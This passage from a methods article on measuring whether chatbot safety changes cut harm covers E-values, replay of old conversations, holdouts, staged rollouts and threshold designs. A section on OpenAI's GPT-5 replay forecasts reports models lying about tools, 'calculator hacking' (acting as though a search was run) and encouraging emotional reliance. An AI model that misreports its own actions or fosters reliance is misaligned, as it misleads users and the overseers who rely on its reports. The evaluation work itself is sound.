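An E-value of 5.2 means that a hidden trait could explain the whole 65% fall if it multiplied the risk of harm by 5.2 and was 5.2 times as common in the old matched set as in the new one. If either number is smaller, the other has to be larger. A trait that multiplied the risk by a and was b times as common in the old set could produce a spurious ratio as low as (a + b − 1)/(ab). If being in crisis raises the risk tenfold, people in crisis would have to be at least 3.6 times as common in the old set to explain a ratio of 0.35, but only 1.2 times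 as common to explain a ratio of 0.85. A 1.2-fold difference between two months seems quite possible.

The last row of the table is there because an estimate can look more robust than its confidence interval. The meta-analysis *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* also had an estimate of 0.85. The E-value for that estimate was 1.63, but the E-value for the confidence limit of 0.98 was only about 1.16.

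### Criticisms of the E-value

The E-value is calculated from the observed ratio alone, so it doesn't show which hidden traits exist or how common they are. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) criticizes some E-value analyses for assuming that the two links are equally strong and that everyone in the exposed group has the trait. The second assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose a tenth of the old conversations came from people in crisis, who faced ten times the usual risk. If all of them had disappeared by the later period, the harm rate would still be 53% of what it was. This trait could not produce a ratio of 0.35, even though its tenfold effect on risk is well above the E-value.

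Critics disagree about whether E-values are too reassuring or not reassuring enough. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a large E-value may offer little protection, because dozens of weak hidden factors could together act as a strong one. Greenland argued that measured characteristics often already account for much of a hidden factor's influence, so a small E-value may cause needless alarm.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, concluded that both criticisms are right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses, and treated the result after adjustment for all 14 available characteristics as the truth. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.15. The unadjusted ratio was 1.24, which had a bias of only 7% and an E-value of 1.79. On the scale that the E-value uses, the combined confounders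 had a strength of 9.93 for their link with the painkillers and 261 for their link with the diagnoses. Someone who knew those two strengths would have expected a huge bias. Because very strong hidden factors can produce only a small bias, it is hard to judge what a given E-value rules out.

Researchers also seem to use E-values mostly to reassure readers. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found 516 E-values in 87 papers. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding was likely to threaten any of their main conclusions. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) replied that the alternative is often worse, since 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They offer no cutoff for a large E-value, and recommend naming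 the likely hidden factors and comparing the E-value with the strength of the measured ones. They also accept that even a large E-value provides little evidence if several important factors are missing.

For chatbot logs, an analyst could divide the rate of harmful answers among people who mention a crisis by the rate among people who don't. If the ratio is around ten, an E-value of 1.6 offers almost no assurance that the estimate isn't due to hidden differences between conversations. The E-value also doesn't account for other sources of bias, such as grading errors caused by the new system's style or a second product change released on the same day.

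### The Microsoft benchmark

An analyst can rarely tell whether these checks give the right answer, because the true effect is unknown. The Windows study mentioned earlier is an exception. Microsoft's experiment covered about 435,000 devices for two weeks in December 2022, and 2.6% of them had the feature. Young and Dillon tried to recover its results from a separate sample of about 445,000 devices, where 4.5% of users had already chosen the feature.

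For a general measure of device performance, the preferred adjustment came close to the experimental result. In the part of the sample where the two groups were comparable, the plain difference between users and non-users was 0.55, against an experimental effect of 0.21. The adjustment, which modelled both who adopted the feature and how devices performed, gave 0.206, but with poorly fitting models the same method did no better than the plain difference.

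All five methods that Young and Dillon tried failed for the outcome the feature was meant to change, which explains the gap between the estimated 54% fall and the true 43% fall. They suspect a missing characteristic, because the ones they had barely predicted this outcome. Among devices with the feature, their model distinguished those with the outcome from those without it only slightly better than chance. An analyst could run the same check on the old chatbot logs. If the matching characteristics hardly predict harm, matching on them can't have removed much bias.

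The sensitivity analysis made the wrong estimate look more robust than the right one. It measured how much of the unexplained variation in both adoption and outcome a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. The figure was 1.31% for the general measure, where the estimate was right, and 74.8% for the targeted outcome, where it was wrong. The test was sound, but the feature had such a large effect on the targeted outcome that no plausible hidden factor could have produced all of it, while a modest one could still exaggerate it.

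The E-value has the same limitation. A 54% fall has an E-value of about 3.8, but a hidden factor with strengths of only 1.8 would be enough to turn a 43% fall into a 54% one. Young and Dillon recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the effect at which a treatment would be worth its cost. A developer that reports a 65% fall could likewise calculate how much hidden drift would reduce it to 40%.

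A placebo check also failed to reveal the bias. Young and Dillon compared devices without the feature in the two samples and found a difference of 0.0035 in the targeted outcome, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.052. The actual bias was about 0.11, well outside that interval. The check left out everyone who had chosen the feature, and the bias probably came from them. Placebo dates have a similar limitation because they leave out everything that happened after the change.

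The benchmark is only an indirect guide to chatbot logs. Users in the Windows data chose whether to adopt, and 69% of adopters were highly engaged, compared with 45% of the others. A full rollout moves everyone, so it does not create that kind of selection. Young and Dillon also observed all the devices over the same two weeks, so drift over time could not bias their comparison. Their results show that careful adjustment with rich data can fail without any of the usual checks detecting it, but not how large the error from drift would be.

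### What to fix in writing

All of these checks leave room for choice. An analyst who has seen the result could drop an awkward placebo date or find a negative control that happens to be flat. The FDA's advice to settle the protocol in advance therefore applies to the checks as well as to the main analysis. Before anyone reads the harms recorded after the change, the developer should write down:

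| Part of the analysis | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The two windows, the eligibility rule, the unit and the denominator |
| Matching | The characteristics, the caliper, the random seed and the share of new logs to keep |
| Grading | The grader's version, instructions and threshold, and the plan for human labels |
| Placebo dates | The rule for choosing them, and how their spread will widen the reported range |
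| Negative controls | Why the change should not affect them, which drift they share, and what counts as a null result |
| Other changes | Every product change between the start of the first window and the end of the last |
| Conclusion | The smallest effect that matters, and the result that would justify claiming it |

For example, the developer might claim a reduction only if the upper confidence limit divided by the lowest placebo ratio is below 1. In the worked case, the estimate of 0.35 would pass, because its upper limit gives 0.42/0.80 = 0.53. The estimate of 0.85 would fail, because 0.97/0.80 = 1.21.

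The developer should choose the real control window before running placebo comparisons, because those comparisons reveal the old system's harm rates. Analyses added later can still be useful, but the developer should report them separately and explain what prompted them.

The developer can check placebo dates and earlier trends before launch, because both checks use only old logs. If harm rates routinely drift by 20% and the safety change will probably cut them by 15%, a comparison of matched logs is unlikely to detect the effect. Learning this before launch gives the developer time to keep some users on the old system for comparison.

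## Designs that recover a concurrent comparison

Legal duties, ethical doubts and shared components can rule out a full randomised trial, but weaker forms of randomisation are often still possible. A developer could keep a small group on the old system for a week or two, or randomise only the order in which users receive the change. The system may also already assign some responses at random.

### A small, short holdout

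A holdout is a small, randomly chosen group of users who keep the old system for a time after the change. In the earlier example, where bad answers fell from 5 to 1.75 per 100,000 messages, two equal groups needed about 500,000 messages each. If everyone outside the holdout has the new system, the developer knows the new rate almost exactly, so the holdout needs only about 370,000 independent messages. A large chatbot could collect those from well under 1% of its users in a week.

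The ethical objection to a control group applies to a holdout too. In this example, the old system would give about 19 bad answers in 370,000 messages and the new one 6 or 7, so a holdout of that size would lead to roughly 12 extra bad answers. That is a small number, but one of them could go to somebody planning suicide. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) adds that malicious users could exploit such an experiment to post harmful content. On a chatbot, someone might open new accounts until one landed in the holdout. Choosing the holdout only from accounts that existed before the announcement would prevent this.

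The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether the change helps. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a randomised test of chatbots that talked with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. The researchers found no significant difference from the control group in any of six outcomes, including the toxicity of later comments and the number of suspensions. The chatbots did no measurable harm either, so the test shows only that a well-meant intervention can fail to help. A holdout could also reveal a change that does harm, as the strict filter mentioned earlier might.

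This reply is persuasive for such a filter, but much less so for a fix that stops a model from giving out suicide methods. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the parts of a release that are very unlikely to do harm, such as helpline numbers, and withhold only the doubtful part from the holdout group. The developer can also end the holdout early if the difference becomes clear. Excluding people who have recently shown signs of crisis would protect them, but the estimate would then leave out the users who matter most.

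### Random order in a staged rollout

Developers often release a change gradually, so some users have to wait anyway. If a developer randomly divides users into ten equal groups and moves one group to the new system each day, users wait no longer on average than under any other ten-day schedule. On the fifth day, half of the users have the new system, and they differ from the other half only by chance.

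The analyst has to compare users of the new and old systems within each day. Suppose the change has no effect, but a news story doubles the harm rate from 100 to 200 per 100,000 conversations between the first day and the ninth. With 10% of users on the new system on the first day and 90% on the ninth, pooling the two days gives 190 per 100,000 for the new system and 110 for the old. The change then appears to raise harm by 73%, although both systems had the same rate on each day.

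A staged rollout fails when harm takes longer to appear than the rollout takes to finish. Emotional reliance on a chatbot might build up over months, but by the eleventh day no one is left on the old system. The design is also vulnerable to the spillovers between friends described earlier, because people in the same school or family would switch on different days.

### Randomness that the system already produces

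Chatbots sample their replies, so the same message can get different answers, and a router may split similar messages between models at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use this variation without running an experiment. Logs normally contain the reply that the user received and what happened next. The method also needs at least one alternative that the system could have shown but did not, and the ratio of the two options' probabilities.

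Each exchange then works like an experiment on one person. The key assumption is that only chance decided which option the user saw, given the two options and their probabilities. The logs don't have to record everything about the user, because the system produced both options for the same person at the same moment. When the probabilities are unequal, the analyst weights each outcome by one over the probability of the option shown.

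Suppose a router sends serious messages to a safer model more often than mild ones, and the safer model halves the rate of harm in both:

| Messages | Chance of the safer model | Harm with the ordinary model | Harm with the safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 serious | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 mild | 50% | 2% | 1% |

In the raw logs, the safer model has 95 harms in 1,400 messages (6.8%) and the ordinary model has 30 in 600 (5.0%), so the safer model looks worse. After weighting, the rates are 5.5% for the safer model and 11% for the ordinary one, which correctly reflects that the safer model halves the harm rate.

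If the system didn't log the probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by rerunning the system several times on the same message, with the same model version, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are). With only a few reruns, the estimated weights (1/p) are too large on average, because 1/p rises steeply when p is small. Athey and colleagues also warn that the second-ranked model doesn't count as an alternative if the router always sends a given message to the same model, because the second-ranked model never had a chance of answering it.

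The method can also estimate the effect of a feature of the replies, such as whether they mention a helpline. This is useful for outcomes that depend on the user, such as whether they return in crisis the next day. A grader can judge how harmful two replies are without any causal method. The estimate also includes the effects of anything that tends to come with the feature. If replies that mention a helpline are also longer and more formal, it includes the effects of length and formality.

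The main limitation for evaluating a safety change is that the old system must still have some chance of responding. After a full rollout, the new system's randomness produces only new-system replies. Comparing those replies can show which work better, but not whether they are better than the old system's replies.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer that kept a working copy of the old system can run it again without exposing any user to it. In a replay, the analyst cuts off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and has another model reply to the remaining text, called the prefix. If both systems answer the same prefixes and the same grader labels the replies, the user, the topic and the date cannot explain a difference between the two systems' labels.

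To estimate the effect on the treated, the analyst should replay the old system on opening messages from after the change. This shows how the old system would have answered the people who wrote in that period, which matching tries to infer from conversations with different people. However, the replay recovers only the first reply in each conversation.

Replaying logged requests through the new system doesn't show how users would respond to its answers. Suppose 1,000 people ask for dangerous information, and the old system answers 100 of them harmfully and the new one 20. A replay would show an 80% fall in harmful answers. But suppose also that 10% of the people the old system refuses reword their request, compared with 30% of those the new system refuses, and that one in ten reworded requests gets a harmful answer from either system. The totals are then about 109 and 49, a fall of 55%.

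Long conversations make this limitation worse. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It scored each new reply but never fed it back into the conversation, so every later prompt contained the original chatbot's answers. A model that would have challenged a delusion at the start therefore had to respond to a conversation in which another chatbot had already encouraged the delusion.

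When the researchers added another 350 earlier messages to the prompt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A replay that keeps only the last few messages could therefore make a system look safer than it is.

Moore and colleagues also show why the old system needs to be replayed alongside the new one. They had selected conversations that contained harmful behaviour, and 86.2% of the original replies in the delusional behaviour category showed it. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure was 50.3%. A model's replies vary randomly, so when a conversation was selected for a bad reply, rerunning the same model will often produce a better one. Comparing the new system's replies with the logged ones would credit the safety change with that improvement.

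### OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The largest published test of replay is an OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They replayed prefixes of conversations with one model using its successor, forecast how often the successor would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the study excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

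For harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have previously caused trouble, were right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of their six misses were ties, because neither model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts on extremism. Counting ties as misses seems fair, since rare failures can fail to show up in a small set of hard prompts, but it widens the gap. With other misbehaviour included, such as lying about tools, replay was right 84% of the time.

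Predicting the actual rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay did not score significantly better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), and it scored better in 11 of 20 categories. That assumption is hard to beat because many rates barely changed between the two models. By a related measure of error, replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

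| Per 100,000 replies | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. The error on emotional reliance is more worrying for safety evaluations, because replay predicted that the rate would fall slightly, but it more than doubled.

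The self-harm row shows the value of replaying both models, which cancels any bias that affects both replays equally. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave 6.2, which is above the forecast of 5.5, so the comparison between replays correctly predicted a fall. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate, which was below 5.5, would have predicted a rise.

### Errors from the traffic and errors from the replay

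Forecasts can go wrong because the prefixes come from an earlier period or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real system. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Comparing those results with GPT-5.4's actual rates shows the error from the replay environment, and comparing the same results with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes shows the error from the change in prefixes.

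The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replays and the software that served users. Tools are a more lasting difficulty, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate test on coding work by OpenAI's employees, the team used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the matching version of the code and other records, a model trying to tell the simulated version from the real one did no better than chance.

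With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is some of the best available evidence on how much changes in traffic alone can alter a chatbot's harm rates, since the model and the grader stayed the same. It suggests that traffic drift over a couple of months is usually modest compared with the study's largest errors. But a factor of 2.5 could still make a safety change with no effect appear to cut a harm rate by 60%, close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI reported for its October 2025 update.

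That comparison is probably too pessimistic for matched logs. The factor of 2.5 comes from the worst of 20 categories, some with only a few cases per 100,000 replies, so chance may account for part of it. The researchers also didn't match the prefixes on anything, and matching on topic and user history should remove some of the difference. The figure does cover more than drift in users, though, because GPT-5.4's earlier replies appear in its prefixes and may have changed what people wrote.

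A further test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations, most of which were at least two years older than the models under study. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were less accurate but still of some use, even though the conversations were old and came from a different group of users.

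### Regions and products that change later

If a developer introduces a safety change in one country before another, the second country can show how harm rates drifted over the same dates. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second country's change from the first's:

effect = (new rate − old rate, first country) − (new rate − old rate, second country).

The key assumption is parallel trends, which means that without the safety change, the harm rate would have changed by the same amount in both countries. The two rates don't have to be equal, so this assumption is weaker than unconfoundedness.

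Suppose a filter launches in Canada while Australia waits a month. Harm falls from 100 to 60 per 100,000 conversations in Canada and from 50 to 45 in Australia. Subtracting Australia's change from Canada's gives an effect of −35 per 100,000, assuming both rates would have fallen by the same amount without the filter. An analyst who instead assumes equal percentage changes would expect Canada's rate to have fallen by a tenth, to 90, and would estimate the effect at −30. The two assumptions cannot both be right when the starting rates differ, so the analyst should choose between them before seeing the results. Data from earlier months may show which assumption has fitted the two countries better.

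The design fails if something else changes the rate of harm in only one of the countries. For example, heavy news coverage of a suicide in Canada could raise harm there and hide most of the filter's benefit. The design also fails if the developer chose Canada first because harm had just spiked there, since the rate would probably have fallen anyway. Having millions of conversations doesn't solve either problem, because there are still only two countries. Staggering the launch across twenty countries in random order would be much more convincing.

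Age groups and products can also provide a concurrent comparison. OpenAI's October 2026 limits on practical information about weapons apply only to teenagers, so adults could serve as the comparison for that part of the change. The start of a school year would confound this comparison because it affects teenagers far more than adults.

Difference-in-differences also works with matched logs when one country gets the change and another doesn't. The analyst matches new conversations to old ones separately in each country, then divides the ratio of new to old harm rates in the country with the change by the same ratio in the other country. The second ratio shows how much matched harm rates drifted in the month of the change, whereas placebo dates only show drift in other months.

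### Projecting the earlier trend

When no region or product waits, an interrupted time series at least allows for a trend. A common version fits the weekly harm rate as

rate = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A + β₃A(t − t*),

where t is the week, t* is the week of the change, and A is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₂ is the immediate jump in the harm rate and β₃ is the change in its slope. If harm had been falling by 2 per 100,000 a week and stood at 100 when the change arrived, the projection for five weeks later is 90. An actual rate of 70 would imply an effect of −20, not −30.

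This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Suppose the launch was in late August and the earlier fall came from the summer holidays. Harm might then have risen to 105 by October without the change, and the true effect would be −35. The effect of a new model released on the same day would be even harder to separate, because it would appear in the same jump. The design has no concurrent control, so it shares the main weakness of matched logs. It is most useful with a second series from an unchanged product, which makes it a form of difference-in-differences.

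### Conversations on either side of a threshold

Some safeguards act only when a classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. For example, a router might send conversations that score above 0.80 for suicide risk to a safer model. Conversations that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike, but mostly get different treatment. Regression discontinuity compares conversations just above and just below the threshold. Because both groups come from the same period, drift over time cannot explain a difference between them.

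Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook automatically hid comments above one score for violence and incitement, and deleted those above a higher score. Among users with no recent violations, having a comment deleted led to an average of 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next week, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the deletion threshold. The effect was still present after 28 days, although by then users were not clearly posting less. Hiding comments had no significant effect.

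The threshold did not fully determine what happened to a comment. Users could report comments below it, and other systems could exempt comments above it. The analyst then divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share treated. Suppose 30% of conversations just below 0.80 and 90% of those just above it go to the safer model, and the harm rate drops from 8% to 5%. The estimated effect is a fall of 3/0.6 = 5 percentage points for conversations that switch models because of the threshold.

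The key assumption is that nothing else relevant to harm changes abruptly at the threshold. It fails if the same score also triggers a banner with crisis resources, because the analyst could not separate the banner's effect from the router's. It can also fail if people learn to word requests so that they score just below the threshold, since determined users would then be concentrated on that side. The comparison should use the first time a user crosses the threshold, because the safeguard can affect every later score.

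Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold. A conversation that scores 0.99 may involve much greater danger, and the safer model might help more or less there. Because comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden, the Facebook study compared deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. A study of a chatbot with several layers of safeguards would have the same problem. If a new model answers everybody, there is no threshold to study.

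### Combining a small holdout with old logs

If a developer accepts a holdout but wants to keep it very small, the old logs can add precision. The simplest way is to count each old conversation as a fraction of a holdout conversation. With a discount factor a between 0 and 1, the estimated harm rate under the old system is

(holdout harms + a × old harms) / (holdout conversations + a × old conversations).

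Setting the discount factor a to 0 ignores the old logs, and setting it to 1 gives their records the same weight as those in the holdout. Statisticians use the same idea in the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to the power a. Polak and colleagues also give each outside record a propensity weight and multiply it by the discount factor. The propensity weight adjusts for measured differences, and the discount allows for possible unmeasured ones.

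Suppose the holdout has 20,000 conversations and 30 harms, a rate of 150 per 100,000. The matched old logs have 200,000 conversations and 240 harms, a rate of 120. If a is 0.1, the old logs count as 20,000 conversations with 24 harms, and the combined rate is 54 in 40,000, or 135 per 100,000. The table assumes that the old system's true rate after the change is 150, and compares the typical error (the root mean square error) when the old logs have drifted with the error when they have not:

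| Discount factor | Combined rate | Typical error if the old logs' true rate is 120 | Typical error if it is 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 135 | 21 | 14 |
| 1 | 123 | 28 | 8 |

A modest discount factor improves the estimate whether or not there was drift. Full borrowing is best without drift, but with drift it is slightly worse than ignoring the old logs, and its narrow confidence interval would hide the error.

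The FDA's 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, distinguishes a fixed discount like this one from dynamic methods, which borrow less when the old and new data disagree. Dynamic methods give some protection against drift, but they need enough concurrent data to detect it. In the example, the gap between 120 and 150 is only about one standard error, so a dynamic method would borrow only a little less. Polak and colleagues accept that dynamic borrowing can reduce but not eliminate the bias from unmeasured differences.

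The FDA asks companies to justify why they need to borrow historical data, and to test in advance how their method would perform if that data were misleading. Drug companies often borrow because a disease has few patients. A chatbot developer has plenty of users, so its only good reason to borrow is to expose fewer of them to the old system. If keeping more users on the old system would be acceptable, a larger holdout is better than borrowing.

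The table compares matched logs with each of these designs:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matched old logs | Measured characteristics | Anything else that changed with the date |
| Holdout | The dates, and all user characteristics apart from chance | Spillovers, and harm that appears after the holdout ends |
| Random order of rollout | The same, within each day | Spillovers, and harm slower than the rollout |
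| Logged randomness | The user, the moment and the pair of options | Wrong probabilities, and features that come bundled together |
| Replay of both systems | The conversation up to the reply | Users' reactions, and an unfaithful replay environment |
| Difference-in-differences | Stable differences between regions, and drift that they share | Events that affect only one region |
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend | A break in the trend, or another change on the same date |
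| Threshold comparison | The dates, and nearly the same risk score | Other safeguards at the same threshold, and different effects away from it |
| Holdout with discounted logs | The dates for the holdout, and measured characteristics for the old logs | Drift, in proportion to the weight on the old logs |
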